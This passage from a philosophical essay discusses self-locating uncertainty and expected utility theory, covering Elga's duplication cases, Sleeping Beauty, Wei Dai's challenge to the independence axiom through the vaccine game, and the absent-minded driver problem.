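That only puts q above zero. To reach one half, Elga returns to Al and adds a coin with a 10% chance of heads. The researchers duplicate Al whichever way it lands, and both men wake up. Elga makes three claims about the man who wakes:

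1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. It should still be 10% on the supposition that he is the original, because the coin had nothing to do with the duplication.
3. It should still be 10% on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is the original, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Let a be his credence that he is the original. By the first two claims, he gives 0.1a to "heads, and I am the original" and 0.9(1−a) to "tails, and I am the duplicate". The third claim then requires

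0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1−a)) = 0.1, and therefore a = 1/2.

If he were 90% confident of being the original, the left side would be 0.5, so he would have to think heads five times as likely on that supposition.

Elga supports the third claim with another story. This time the researchers put one man into a coma before morning. If the coin lands heads, it is the duplicate, and if it lands tails, it is Al. Whoever wakes up knows that either the coin landed heads and he is the original, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Al was certain beforehand that somebody would wake up in this state, so Elga argues that waking up in it is no evidence about how the coin landed. If Al trusted his memories instead, he would wake up and conclude that he had escaped the coma, but the duplicate would conclude the same about himself.

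*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) argues that this reasoning is circular. Someone who starts out 90% confident of being the original will regard waking up at all as evidence for heads, and the formula above then puts his probability of heads at 50%. It gives 10% only if he starts out 50% confident of being the original. This objection is logically correct, but Elga's remark about the relieved duplicate still has some force, because treating either result of a coin toss as good news is a poor way to learn about the coin.

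Elga limits the principle to people in the same world. Otherwise each of us would have to take the possibility of being a brain in a vat in another world as seriously as our ordinary lives. Schwarz, in *Indifference*, asks why sharing a world should matter any more than sharing a city, and adds that the principle lets a sceptic with enough skill and money win any argument by building brains in vats. Elga is uneasy about this too. Dr Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in his base, all in the same state of mind as him and due to be tortured if they surrendered. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains, leading to a "brain race" with the Earth at stake.

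Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that the indifference principle confuses uncertainty with risk. This resembles the objection about Ellsberg's urn, that having no reason to favour either possibility is different from knowing that the odds are even.

A more recent objection accepts that Dr Evil's evidence supports his being Dr Evil and his being the duplicate equally, but denies that his beliefs must match the evidence. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, holds that he should stay confident that he is Dr Evil, because he was sure of it before the message and never thought that the existence of a duplicate would bear on it. If people dropped such beliefs, they could also manipulate what they believe. Someone with a worrying lump in her neck could have a hundred copies of herself made, all with harmless lumps, and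 become confident that her own was harmless.

Schwarz also describes a sure loss. On Monday a man pays 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he once went to school. By Saturday he has a duplicate, isn't sure which of them he is, and sells the ticket back for 60 cents. Someone who thinks belief should follow evidence can answer that he has lost information, which often costs money. Schwarz replies that the man didn't have to lose it, since he could have kept his old belief. But only the original is certain to lose money. A duplicate who makes the equivalent bet, paying 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he never went to school, gains 60 cents, so whether the bets were a mistake depends partly on whether the duplicate's gain counts too.

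### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty problem combines uncertainty about location with ordinary uncertainty about a coin. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing every trace Monday left on her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

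*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) reprints the short cases for 1/2 and 1/3 from Elga's 2000 paper, which introduced the problem. The case for 1/2 is that Beauty was sure on Sunday that the coin was fair, knew that she would wake up, and has learned nothing new since. The case for 1/3 is that 100 runs of the experiment would produce about 50 wakings after heads and 100 after tails.

The argument from frequencies depends on counting every waking once, but Elga's longer argument for 1/3 doesn't. Beauty might be in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. The two tails situations belong to the same world, so by the equal-credence principle they deserve equal credence. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) stresses that the principle doesn't extend to the heads situation, which belongs to a different world, so the argument needs another step. The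 experimenters wake Beauty on Monday in any case, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. If she learned that it was Monday, she should therefore give heads 1/2, so "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" also deserve equal credence. All three situations then get 1/3.

Lewis argued in 2001 that when Beauty wakes up, she should give heads a probability of 1/2 and each of the two tails situations 1/4. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, which is odd because the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. "Double halfers" say her credence in heads should be 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, but this requires giving up the usual rule for revising credences, which produced the 2/3.

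Each side can claim that its credence is the most accurate, because the answer depends on how we count errors across wakings. Suppose the penalty for a credence x in heads is its squared distance from the truth, so (1−x)² after heads and x² after tails. If we add up the penalties from every waking, the tails penalty counts twice, and the expected total ½(1−x)² + x² is smallest at x = 1/3. If we instead average the penalties within each run of the experiment, the expected value is ½(1−x)² + ½x², which is smallest at x = 1/2.

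The dispute continues. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) describes 1/3 as the dominant answer, but defends 1/2 and tries to refute the proofs of 1/3. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, thinks both sides are partly right, because Beauty's evidence on Monday morning supports 1/3, but revising her Sunday beliefs in the way that maximizes expected accuracy gives 1/2. That would explain why neither side can persuade the other, but it leaves open which probability she should use to calculate expected utilities. How she should bet is a separate question, because she may place the same bet twice if the coin lands tails.

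### When location is evidence about the world

The puzzle becomes much easier if, after tails, the experimenters toss a second coin to choose Monday or Tuesday and wake Beauty only on that day. Her three possible situations then belong to three different worlds, and the chances of the coins give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as Lewis's numbers for the original puzzle. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* reports that another philosopher, Peter Lewis, used a quantum version of the second coin to argue for 1/2, though he still preferred 1/3. Others reply that changing the situation in this way changes the right answer.

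Emily Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of self-locating uncertainty. Uncertainty is *superficially* self-locating if each location one might be at belongs to a different possible world. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has superficial uncertainty, because in each possible world she woke at just one time. Uncertainty is *purely* self-locating if the locations all belong to the same world. Al's uncertainty is pure in Elga's original story and superficial in the version where a coin decides whether the researchers replace him with a duplicate. The Sleeping Beauty problem involves both kinds.

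In superficial cases, learning one's location also provides evidence about the world. If the woman without an alarm sees that it is seven, she learns how long she slept, and perhaps something about her health. In a pure case, Al could learn that he is the original and know no more about the world than before. Adlam concludes that purely self-locating information should never change anyone's credences about the world, and that the double halfers are therefore right about Sleeping Beauty.

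Nearly all self-locating uncertainty in daily life is superficial, and a VNM lottery can include it. Physics may make the pure kind much more common. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) argues that, in a branching quantum universe, almost all of our beliefs are about our location.

### Whether anything fixes the weights

Adlam argues that in pure cases, rationality requires only that location weights be consistent with one another. Part of the argument is practical. In an example from *Questioning Self-Location*, scientists replace a woman with seven duplicates and dye each one's hair a different colour of the rainbow. Before looking in a mirror, each duplicate bets on her own colour. If they want the greatest total winnings, they should bet as though all seven colours were equally likely. But if the one with red hair will die before she can spend any money, they might reasonably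 decide to ignore her winnings, and then they should bet as though none of them could have red hair.

Other goals lead to other probabilities. Suppose five copies carry the labels 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and each has a body mass proportional to her label. Each bets on her own label, and since they think exactly alike, they all place the same bet. A bet on 1 produces two winners, and a bet on any other label produces one. But if they weight each copy's winnings by her mass, a bet on 10 scores 10 and a bet on 1 scores 2. They should then act as if the probability of being the heaviest copy were 10/18.

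An ordinary bet also depends on the bettor's goal, but a gambler who has decided to win as much money as possible still has to find out whether the die is loaded. The copies have nothing left to find out once they have decided how much each of them counts, because those weights already are the "probabilities". Adlam therefore interprets pure credences, for practical purposes, as a measure of how much one cares about each person. Mr Smith's bets were similarly ambiguous, since they revealed only products of probability and value. But he did have a belief about his wife's operation, whereas Adlam thinks that in a pure case there is no fact for such a belief to be about.

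The other part of the argument concerns truth. A rule of equal credence needs a list of possibilities. A die can land on "one" or "not one", yet nobody should give each of these 1/2. We count the faces because of how people throw dice, and we can check that this is right by throwing some. In a pure case we have no such way to choose what to count or to check the choice, because no process put Al into one of the two bodies. Elga counts people, and nothing about the situation shows that this is better than counting kilograms.

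Adlam also rejects Elga's third claim about the coin. If Al is told that "either it landed heads and you are the original, or it landed tails and you are the duplicate", he has only one possible location in each world. His uncertainty is then only superficially about his location, and the coin's 10% chance of heads applies. Adlam sees no reason to apply that probability to Al's situation before he was told this.

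### What defenders can say

In Elga's variant of the coma story, both men wake up, and five minutes later the researchers put one of them into a coma, following the coin as before. The man who is still awake then has the information that Adlam sets apart. If he had credences when he woke and revises them in the usual way, he arrives at 10% for heads only if he began at one half. Adlam can avoid this by denying that the usual rule applies, and does recommend keeping credences about worlds separate from credences about locations. That position is consistent, but it gives up the main attraction of centred worlds, which was that the ordinary theory would carry over unchanged.

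The objection about the missing process is also weaker than it seems. Someone guessing the thousandth digit of pi would sensibly give each possible digit a probability of one tenth, even though no process selected the digit. Adlam could answer that the guesser can test this rule on other digits, while Al's record of past duplications depends on which man's record we look at.

The philosopher David Builes argues that nothing could make one location a better hypothesis than another, since neither is simpler or explains more. He adds that if Al favours the first location, so does his twin, and one of them will be misled. Adlam replies that when no kind of reason could ever bear on a question, perhaps any answer is allowed, and that a disagreement shows an error only if there is a single correct answer.

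Adlam credits Kelvin McQueen with an argument that is harder to resist. Suppose a thousand people are in exactly my state of mind. If none of them is a simulation, I can be certain that I am not one. If exactly one of them is, surely I should still be nearly certain. Adlam answers that my certainty in the first case comes from an impersonal fact, that no simulation has experiences like mine, and that this fact no longer holds at all once one simulation has them. This explains the first certainty well enough, but it does less to make it believable that, in the second case, one of the thousand could be certain of being the simulation without making any mistake. Defenders of equal weights have a good case that this is the sensible choice when people are exactly alike, but they have not shown that someone who assigns different weights is irrational in the way that someone with inconsistent credences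 is.

### Preferences about who to be

Even if Al must give each location a credence of one half, the VNM theorem doesn't yet apply to him, because it is about preferences. Its outcomes would have to be centred too, such as "being the original, with a ticket" and "being the duplicate, with dinner". Al would have to rank these outcomes, and their mixtures for every probability p between 0 and 1, in a way that satisfies continuity and independence.

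People do have some preferences about which person in a world they are. Lingens wants to be the man who gets out, not merely to live in a world where someone does. Lewis's two gods think their world is the best there could be, and neither much cares which of the two he is. Al may care more about which man he is.

If he does care which one he is, dinner is no longer a single outcome. Suppose dinner is worth 0.6 to him as the original and 0.4 as the duplicate, while the ticket is worth 1 to the original and an empty envelope is worth 0 to the duplicate. With even weights, dinner is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the envelope is also worth 0.5. He preferred the dinner at the start, with the same credence, and is now indifferent only because his feelings about being the duplicate have changed.

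To measure these utilities in the usual way, we would have to offer Al mixtures with other values of p. A wheel can give him a 60% chance of a ticket, but in Elga's story it can't give him a 60% chance of being the original. We could ask him to imagine having that chance, though Savage's critics complained that his constant acts require the same kind of imagining. Lewis would probably not have objected, since he suggested that someone could want to be a poached egg, which is impossible for a person. Or the researchers could change the weights by making more duplicates. With four duplicates, the equal-credence principle puts Al's chance of being the original at 1/5, but there are then five men instead of two, and he may care about that too.

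Independence would have to hold for all of these mixtures. Samuelson came to accept it for lotteries because the holder receives only one of the prizes. In Al's case, both men wake up, and Al may care about what happens to each of them.

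## The argument that location weights do not form lotteries

The original and the duplicate both wake up, so what happens to one does not rule out what happens to the other. Wei Dai (2009) argued in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that the independence axiom therefore makes no sense when p is a location weight, and that expected utility theory may not apply to self-locating uncertainty. Dai posted the argument on LessWrong, where readers were still debating it in 2024.

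In an ordinary mixture pA + (1−p)C, A and C are alternative ways the world might be. If a coin gives A on heads and C on tails, only one of them happens. An agent deciding whether to replace A with B can ignore C, because C doesn't occur in any world where the replacement matters. This is also why we can calculate an option's utility separately for each state and then add the results.

Now let p be Al's weight on being the original. A then happens to the original and C to the duplicate, both in the same world, so they may affect each other physically. In an example from the discussion, one button pays $100, another pays $1,000 from a box, and a third destroys whatever is in the box. The $1,000 button is better than the $100 button unless someone at an earlier location has already emptied the box.

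The value the agent places on A may also depend on C, and vice versa, even if neither physically affects the other. A parent of twins might not mind whether either child learns the piano or the violin, but want the twins to learn different instruments. The value of piano lessons for one child then depends on what the other is learning.

If we tried to avoid both problems by letting A stand for everything that happens in the world, and not just for what happens to one man, pA + (1−p)C would give a single world two incompatible histories, which Dai called nonsensical. Dai's argument is therefore a dilemma, in which "local" consequences, which concern one location, may have no utility of their own, and "global" consequences are the same for everyone in the world.

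### Prizes that arrive together

An example from the HET Website's *The Early Debates* shows that independence depends on prizes that exclude each other. Suppose someone prefers a Paris ticket to a London ticket. One travel agency offers a gamble that yields either a Paris ticket or London theatre vouchers, and another offers a gamble that yields either a London ticket or the vouchers. The vouchers don't make the London gamble more attractive, because she can't win them together with the London ticket. She should therefore still go to the agency that offers Paris.

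Suppose instead that the original gets the ticket and the duplicate gets the vouchers. If the two men are on good terms, the original can take the vouchers to London. Al might then rationally prefer Paris when the other man gets nothing and London when the other man gets vouchers.

Economists have a separate axiom for goods that people hold at the same time, which Fishburn and Wakker call conjoint independence. If two bundles share some components, a preference between the bundles should not depend on what those components are. This is mathematically the same condition as Savage's sure-thing principle, with goods in place of states, but the reasons for accepting it are quite different. Irving Fisher recognised in 1892 that goods can complement or replace each other, so an extra apple may be worth less to someone who already has plenty of pears. For goods, the condition is an assumption about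 tastes, and people whose tastes violate it are not making a mistake. A world that contains both Al and his duplicate is more like a bundle with one component for each man than like a lottery.

*The Solution to Sleeping Beauty* (2024) raises a related objection about probability itself. Beauty's Monday and Tuesday wakings happen one after the other, so they do not exclude each other and cannot both appear in a list of mutually exclusive outcomes. A defender of centred worlds can reasonably reply that "I am now in the Monday waking" and "I am now in the Tuesday waking" do exclude each other, so Beauty can divide her credence between them. But Samuelson's argument for independence requires prizes that exclude each other, and exclusive beliefs about one's location do not provide them. Elga could therefore be right that Al should give each location a credence of one half, and Dai could still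 be right that these credences do not form lotteries.

Vladimir Nesov, one of the first people to reply to Dai, thought that independence is only an approximation for ordinary uncertainty too. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two agents will exist, and each agent could produce more of what the other values than of what it values itself. Before the toss, a plan for whichever agent exists to serve the other's values is better by both agents' standards. What an agent should do after heads would then depend on what would have happened after tails. This requires the agent who exists to act for the sake of a world that turned out not to be real, and several readers refused to accept that. Dai's argument does not require this, because both men in his example exist.

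### The vaccine game

Suppose the researchers have two vaccines, exactly one of which works, and each has a 50% chance of being that one. Al and his duplicate wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to the man who presses it, and button B gives him vaccine B. The third, the split button, gives him vaccine A if he is the original and vaccine B if he is the duplicate. Both men want an effective vaccine to reach at least one of them. They think exactly alike, so they will press the same button.

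| Original gets | Duplicate gets | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 |
| B | B | 0.5 |
| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 1 |

They should obviously press the split button. The difficulty arises if we describe this choice as a lottery over the prizes "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B", with p as the weight on being the original. The split button is then the mixture pA + (1−p)B. Independence must hold for any common part C of two mixtures, so we can substitute each vaccine for C.

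If C is A, the axiom compares pA + (1−p)A with pB + (1−p)A. In the first, both men get A, which scores 0.5. In the second, the original gets B and the duplicate gets A, which scores 1. Al prefers the second, so the axiom requires him to prefer B to A.

If C is B, the comparison is between pA + (1−p)B and pB + (1−p)B. In this case the first scores 1 and the second 0.5, so the agent must prefer A to B.

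He can't do both. A reader objected that the derivation assumes Al prefers vaccine A, a preference Dai had just said he couldn't have. But the conflict arises whatever Al thinks of the vaccines on their own. If he prefers A, the case where C is A contradicts the axiom, and if he prefers B, the case where C is B does. If he is indifferent, substitution implies that all four rows of the table are equally good. If he doesn't rank the two at all, he can't prefer one row to another in either comparison without violating the axiom.

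This holds for any p strictly between 0 and 1. If Al were 90% confident of being the original, the split button would still score 1. In a real lottery between two unequal prizes, raising the chance of the better one always makes the lottery better. A real lottery also never ranks above both its prizes. If a coin toss decided which vaccine both men received, the result would score 0.5, the same as giving both men either vaccine for certain.

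### Two presses and no memory

Another reader of Dai's post worked out a game in which the interaction is physical. A woman enters a room and presses one of two buttons. Button X pays $100 with probability p every time. Button Y pays $150 with probability p, but never pays again once it has paid. Someone then erases her memory and sends her in a second time. She can't tell the two visits apart and has no coin to toss, so she presses the same button on both.

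Pressing X twice is worth 200p. Pressing Y twice wins $150 unless both presses fail, so it is worth 150(1 − (1−p)²), or 150(2p − p²).

| p | X twice | Y twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $40 | $54 |
| 0.5 | $100 | $112.50 |
| 2/3 | $133.33 | $133.33 |
| 0.9 | $180 | $148.50 |

She should press Y if p is below 2/3 and X if it is above. This may look like a violation of independence, because she prefers $150 to $100 and so should prefer a chance p of $150 to a chance p of $100 for every p above 0.

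The reader who proposed the game thought the independence axiom was safe, because pressing Y doesn't give her a chance p of $150. With probability one half this is her second visit, and in that case Y has already paid with probability p. So Y can still pay with probability 1 − p/2, and pressing it wins with probability p(1 − p/2). Pressing Y is then worth 150p(1 − p/2) and pressing X is worth 100p, which are equal at p = 2/3. The buttons have different odds, so independence doesn't apply to the comparison.

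This is correct, and the location weight of one half behaves here like an ordinary probability. But the calculation assumes that she also presses Y on the other visit. If she presses X on that visit, the $150 is certainly still available and Y wins with probability p. So the odds in her lottery depend on the choice she is using it to make, whereas the probabilities in a VNM lottery are fixed before anyone ranks it.

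The dependence also makes a practical difference. Two partners could agree beforehand that one will press X and the other Y, for a total of 250p. That is always better than pressing X twice, and it is better than pressing Y twice whenever p is above 1/3. The woman with no memory can't follow this plan, because she doesn't know which visit is which.

### Treating each location as a separate state

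One defender of the axiom replied to Dai that a different location is a different state, and that a description of the world is incomplete until it specifies who the agent is. The reply also required the agent to know which person it is. Another reader fairly called that a refusal to answer, since Al doesn't know. Lewis's centred worlds also specify who the agent is, but they don't require the agent to know.

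For the repair to work, each prize has to include what the other man gets, since Al cares about it:

| | Al is the original | Al is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | both get A (0.5) | both get A (0.5) |
| Press B | both get B (0.5) | both get B (0.5) |
| Press split | Al gets A, the other man B (1) | Al gets B, the other man A (1) |

The split button now has an expected utility of 1 whatever weights Al gives to the two columns. It is no longer a mixture of the other two buttons' prizes, so independence doesn't constrain how it compares with them. In 2024 a reader compared the game to the case of a mother with one car to give away. She is indifferent between giving it to her son and to her daughter, but would rather toss a coin. If the fairness of the toss is part of what she values, the toss is more than an even mixture of the two gifts. Dai agreed that the vaccine game could be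 read in a similar way.

This reply preserves the axiom, but the lotteries it requires are strange. Independence compares mixtures that differ in only one part. In the table, however, the entries in a row describe the same two injections from two points of view. If the original gets A and the duplicate gets B, the left-hand entry must be "Al gets A, the other man B" and the right-hand entry must be "Al gets B, the other man A", so no button could change one entry without changing the other.

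The axiom nevertheless applies to combinations such as "if I am the original, I get A and he gets B, but if I am the duplicate, we both get A". In that world the duplicate would have to both get vaccine B and not get it. Savage's constant acts included prizes that were themselves impossible, such as a dry concert in the rain, but here each prize is possible and they just can't be combined this way. Al might be able to rank such combinations in his imagination, but nobody could offer him one, so we could never tell from his actual choices whether he obeys the axiom.

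### Describing the whole world

Dai also considered prizes that describe the whole world, such as "both men get vaccine A". Such a prize is the same whichever man Al is, so the location weights don't affect the calculation. The only probability left is the 50% chance that a given vaccine works, and whether it works is an ordinary fact about the world that Al doesn't know.

All the VNM axioms can then hold. If a coin decides whether both men get A or each gets a different vaccine, the result scores 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, as a mixture should. But this reply restricts the independence axiom to mixtures in which p stands for uncertainty about which world is actual, so the theorem no longer covers Al's uncertainty about which man he is. Dai later developed updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates whole plans in this way, and included self-locating uncertainty in a *List of Problems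 That Motivated UDT* (2012).

Global prizes suit the vaccine game because both men want the same thing. They suit Lingens less well because he wants to be the man who gets out of the library, and a description of the whole world doesn't specify which man he is. He could translate his wish into a preference about the world, perhaps by caring equally about every man who might be him, but that is a different wish. In the 2024 exchange, Dai recalled removing everything self-locating from updateless decision theory because it was too hard to think about, and only later noticing that people plausibly do have self-locating values and that translating them into preferences about the world may not be straightforward.

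### Holding the other man's press fixed

A reader called cousin_it restated the vaccine game as an experiment with two players in numbered rooms. Each has buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and both win $100 if they choose different numbers. The answer is obvious, and cousin_it asked what was interesting about it. Dai replied that the paradox disappears because game theory does account for interactions between players, but that the solution never uses a player's probability of being in a particular room.

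In a game, each player works out the best response to what the other does. If the other man gets vaccine A, Al would rather have B, because that raises the score from 0.5 to 1. If the other man gets B, Al would rather have A. With the other man's vaccine fixed, Al's preferences among lotteries can satisfy independence. So this reply saves the axiom only in a conditional form, because Al now has a separate ranking of the two vaccines for each one the other man might get, rather than a single ranking.

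He also needs some way to predict which button the other man will press, and the axioms don't supply one. If both men expect the split button, neither gains by pressing anything else. But suppose each man tosses a coin to choose between A and B. Whatever Al presses, there is an even chance that the two vaccines will differ, so every button scores 0.75. He is indifferent between all three and has no reason to stop tossing the coin, though both men would be better off if they pressed split.

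*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which a player forgets earlier moves, and points out that these games also describe an agent who exists in several copies. It distinguishes two ways to consider a change of plan. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, the player asks what would happen if she changed her action once and kept to her plan at every other point that looks the same. Under evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about her other choices, she supposes that she makes the same change at all of those points. Tossing coins is stable for Al on the causal view but not on the evidential view, where he would suppose that both men switch to the split button.

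The stable plans can be far worse than the best one. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which a player chooses left or right twice and forgets her first choice before making the second. Two rights pay 2, two lefts pay 1, and one of each pays nothing. If she expects to go left at the other point, she should go left at this one, even if two rights pay a million.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes a game in which causal reasoning leads to the worse of two plans. Beauty wakes on three days, with no memory of the other days, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she makes the same choice on both of the other days. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right today raises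 her total from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both, pressing Right today raises it from nothing to $100. So she presses Right every time and gets $100, when pressing Left every time would have given her $200. Nobody disputes that each day should get a weight of one third, and no other weights would have changed her reasoning, because the payments depend only on how often she presses Right.

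In 2024 Dai suggested that the vaccine game is more of an argument against causal decision theory than against independence, but that the point about physical interaction might still stand. On this view, a causal reasoner ignores the link between the two men's choices, so he has to treat the split button as a 50% chance of each vaccine. This probably concedes too much, because a causal reasoner can still care which vaccine the other man gets, and if he expects the other man to press split, he can see that pressing it himself guarantees one of each. The conflict with independence came from describing the prizes as if only one man mattered. Causal reasoning instead explains why two men who toss coins might never stop.

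### When the weights do behave like probabilities

Location weights cause none of this trouble if the locations don't interact. Conitzer calls a game additive if what Beauty does on one waking doesn't affect how often she wakes or what she knows on later wakings, and if each action changes her total payment by an amount that doesn't depend on her other actions. In an additive game, she can judge each waking separately and add up the results, much as we add up the states in an ordinary lottery.

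Conitzer proved that one way of assigning the weights always works for a causal reasoner in such games. The reasoner weights each waking in proportion to the probability of its coin result, which gives heads 1/3 in the original Sleeping Beauty problem. If she maximises expected utility with these weights on every waking, she also maximises her expected total as calculated before the experiment, because each waking contributes to that total in the same proportion.

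With two men and two vaccines, there is a simple test for additivity. If each man's vaccine makes its own separate contribution to the score, then

score(A, A) + score(B, B) = score(A, B) + score(B, A),

because each side includes every contribution exactly once. In the vaccine game, the left side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the right side is 1 + 1 = 2. Choosing a different scale would not help. Both combinations on the right are better than both on the left, so their total will be higher on any scale that respects Al's preferences.

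Whether Al's original choice between dinner and the envelope passes the test depends on what he values. Suppose he counts each man's evening separately, with the concert worth 1, dinner 0.6 and nothing 0. If both men take the envelope, one gets a ticket and the other gets nothing, for a total of 1. If both take dinner, the total is 1.2. Dividing by two gives 0.5 and 0.6, the same values we found by treating the envelope as a lottery. But suppose Al only wants one of them to hear the concert and tell the other about it. The envelope achieves this for certain and dinner never does, so he should take the envelope.

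Both versions of Al can be half confident that they are the original. The envelope behaves like a lottery for one and not the other solely because they value the combination of the two evenings differently.

### Indifference between things with no value of their own

Al is indifferent between both men getting vaccine A and both getting vaccine B. Each option scores 0.5. This is a real tie rather than a missing ranking, since he would prefer A for both if it came with a dollar for each man.

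If substitution held, this tie would make the two vaccines interchangeable, but replacing one man's A with B raises the score from 0.5 to 1. The score of a combination therefore depends on which vaccines are in it, not just on how each ranks alone.

The question could also be about Al's own injection, with the other man's already settled. Then Al prefers whichever vaccine the other man didn't get. If he thinks the other man was equally likely to have got either one, A and B each score 0.75 and Al is indifferent, but only until he learns which vaccine the other man got.

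New information can also break an ordinary tie. Someone indifferent between bets on heads and tails stops being indifferent when she sees the coin, but she values the prize as she did before and has only learned which bet wins it. Al has learned nothing about how well either vaccine works, yet he values the vaccines differently because of the news about the other man.

This also defeats the usual method of measuring utility, because Al's answers would depend on which vaccine the other man has had. Giving Al vaccine A raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1 if the other man has had vaccine B, but adds nothing if the other man has had vaccine A. Vaccine A is worth half the utility scale to Al in the first case and zero in the second, so a location weight has no single number u(A) to multiply.

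## Choosing a policy, with probabilities only over worlds

If no single number fits "I get vaccine A", Al can score something larger instead. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it could face, with the same rule for situations it can't tell apart. Once we know Al's policy, we know what happens to both men, so we can score it without asking which of them he is:

value of a policy = the sum of P(w) × u(what happens in world w if the agent follows the policy), over all possible worlds w.

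The choice between dinner and the envelope involves only one possible world, so this sum has only one term. Al compares two dinners against one concert plus one empty evening, and his credence of one half in being the original doesn't affect the comparison.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) contains the standard test of this idea. A man in a bar late at night is planning his drive home on the highway. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

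If he has to decide firmly, he can't get home. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. He can do better by leaving each choice to chance. Let q be his chance of continuing at an intersection. He takes the first exit with probability 1−q, gets home with probability q(1−q) and reaches the motel with probability q², so the policy is worth

0 × (1−q) + 4 × q(1−q) + 1 × q² = 4q − 3q².

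This is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

His average payoff depends on when he randomises. If he tosses one coin in the bar and obeys it at both intersections, he gets 0 or 1 with equal chances, an average of 0.5. If he tosses a separate coin at each intersection, he averages 1.25, which beats both firm policies. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising at the moment of action can beat every firm policy only if the agent might face the same decision twice without knowing it.

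### Planning again at the intersection

Suppose the driver settles on q = 2/3, sets off and reaches an intersection. How confident should he be that it is the first? In 300 trips he would pass the first intersection 300 times and reach the second about 200 times, so Piccione and Rubinstein find a credence of 0.6 natural. If he is at the first, continuing with chance q is worth 4q − 3q², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1−q) + q, or 4 − 3q. He now looks for the q that maximises

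0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q².

The answer is q = 1/3. He wants to exit twice as often as he planned, although his tastes have not changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection. If he always followed this reasoning, he would average a payoff of only 1 per trip.

A different credence doesn't remove the conflict. If he gives credence a to being at the first intersection, the best new q is (7a − 3)/(6a), or 0 if that is negative, and this equals 2/3 only if a is 1. He can't settle at 1/3 either. With that policy he would reach the second intersection on only a third of his trips, so his credence in being at the first should be 0.75, which makes the best q 1/2. The only policy he would not want to revise is q = 4/9.

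In a LessWrong discussion of the driver, readers tried letting his credence change with q. The expected payoff at an intersection is then (8q − 6q²)/(1+q), which is highest at about q = 0.53. One reader pointed out that this counts some trips twice. The first exit pays nothing, so every trip that pays anything reaches both intersections. The numerator is therefore double the policy's value, and the denominator is the average number of intersections per trip. The driver would be maximising his average payoff per intersection, although he is paid per trip.

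| How the driver chooses | Chance of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best policy in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Plans again once, with credence 0.6 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Plans again until nothing changes | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Maximises the average per intersection | 0.53 | 1.28 |

Piccione and Rubinstein connect the problem to Savage's requirement that states not depend on the agent's acts. Whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first. His probability of 0.6 therefore depends on the kind of choice he is using it to make, as did the odds for the woman who pressed a button twice.

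In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) blames the paradox on the thirder's way of assigning credences, which counts every intersection once, and argues that halfers avoid it. A halfer keeps the probabilities that the three possible trips had in the bar and divides each trip's probability among the intersections on it. The expected payoff of the whole trip is still 4q − 3q² when he reaches an intersection, so he has no reason to change his plan. But he must let his credence about where he is change with q. At q = 2/3, his credence that he is at the first intersection is also 2/3, and if he holds it fixed while looking for a better plan, he will choose q = 5/12.

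### Holding the other intersection fixed

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one intersection can decide only what he does there, and that he should treat the chance of continuing at the other intersection as fixed.

Suppose the driver's probability of continuing at the other intersection is fixed at 2/3, and he has credence 0.6 in being at the first intersection. If he exits, his expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first, he has a 2/3 chance of the motel and a 1/3 chance of home, for an expected payoff of 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. The expected payoff of continuing is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

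Exiting and continuing tie only because of his policy. If his fixed chance of continuing is r, his credence in being at the first intersection is 1/(1+r). Exiting is then worth 4r/(1+r) and continuing (4 − 2r)/(1+r), which are equal only at r = 2/3. If he expected himself to continue more often than that, he would strictly prefer to exit, and if less often, to continue. This differs from ordinary indifference between two lotteries, which would persist whatever the person planned to do.

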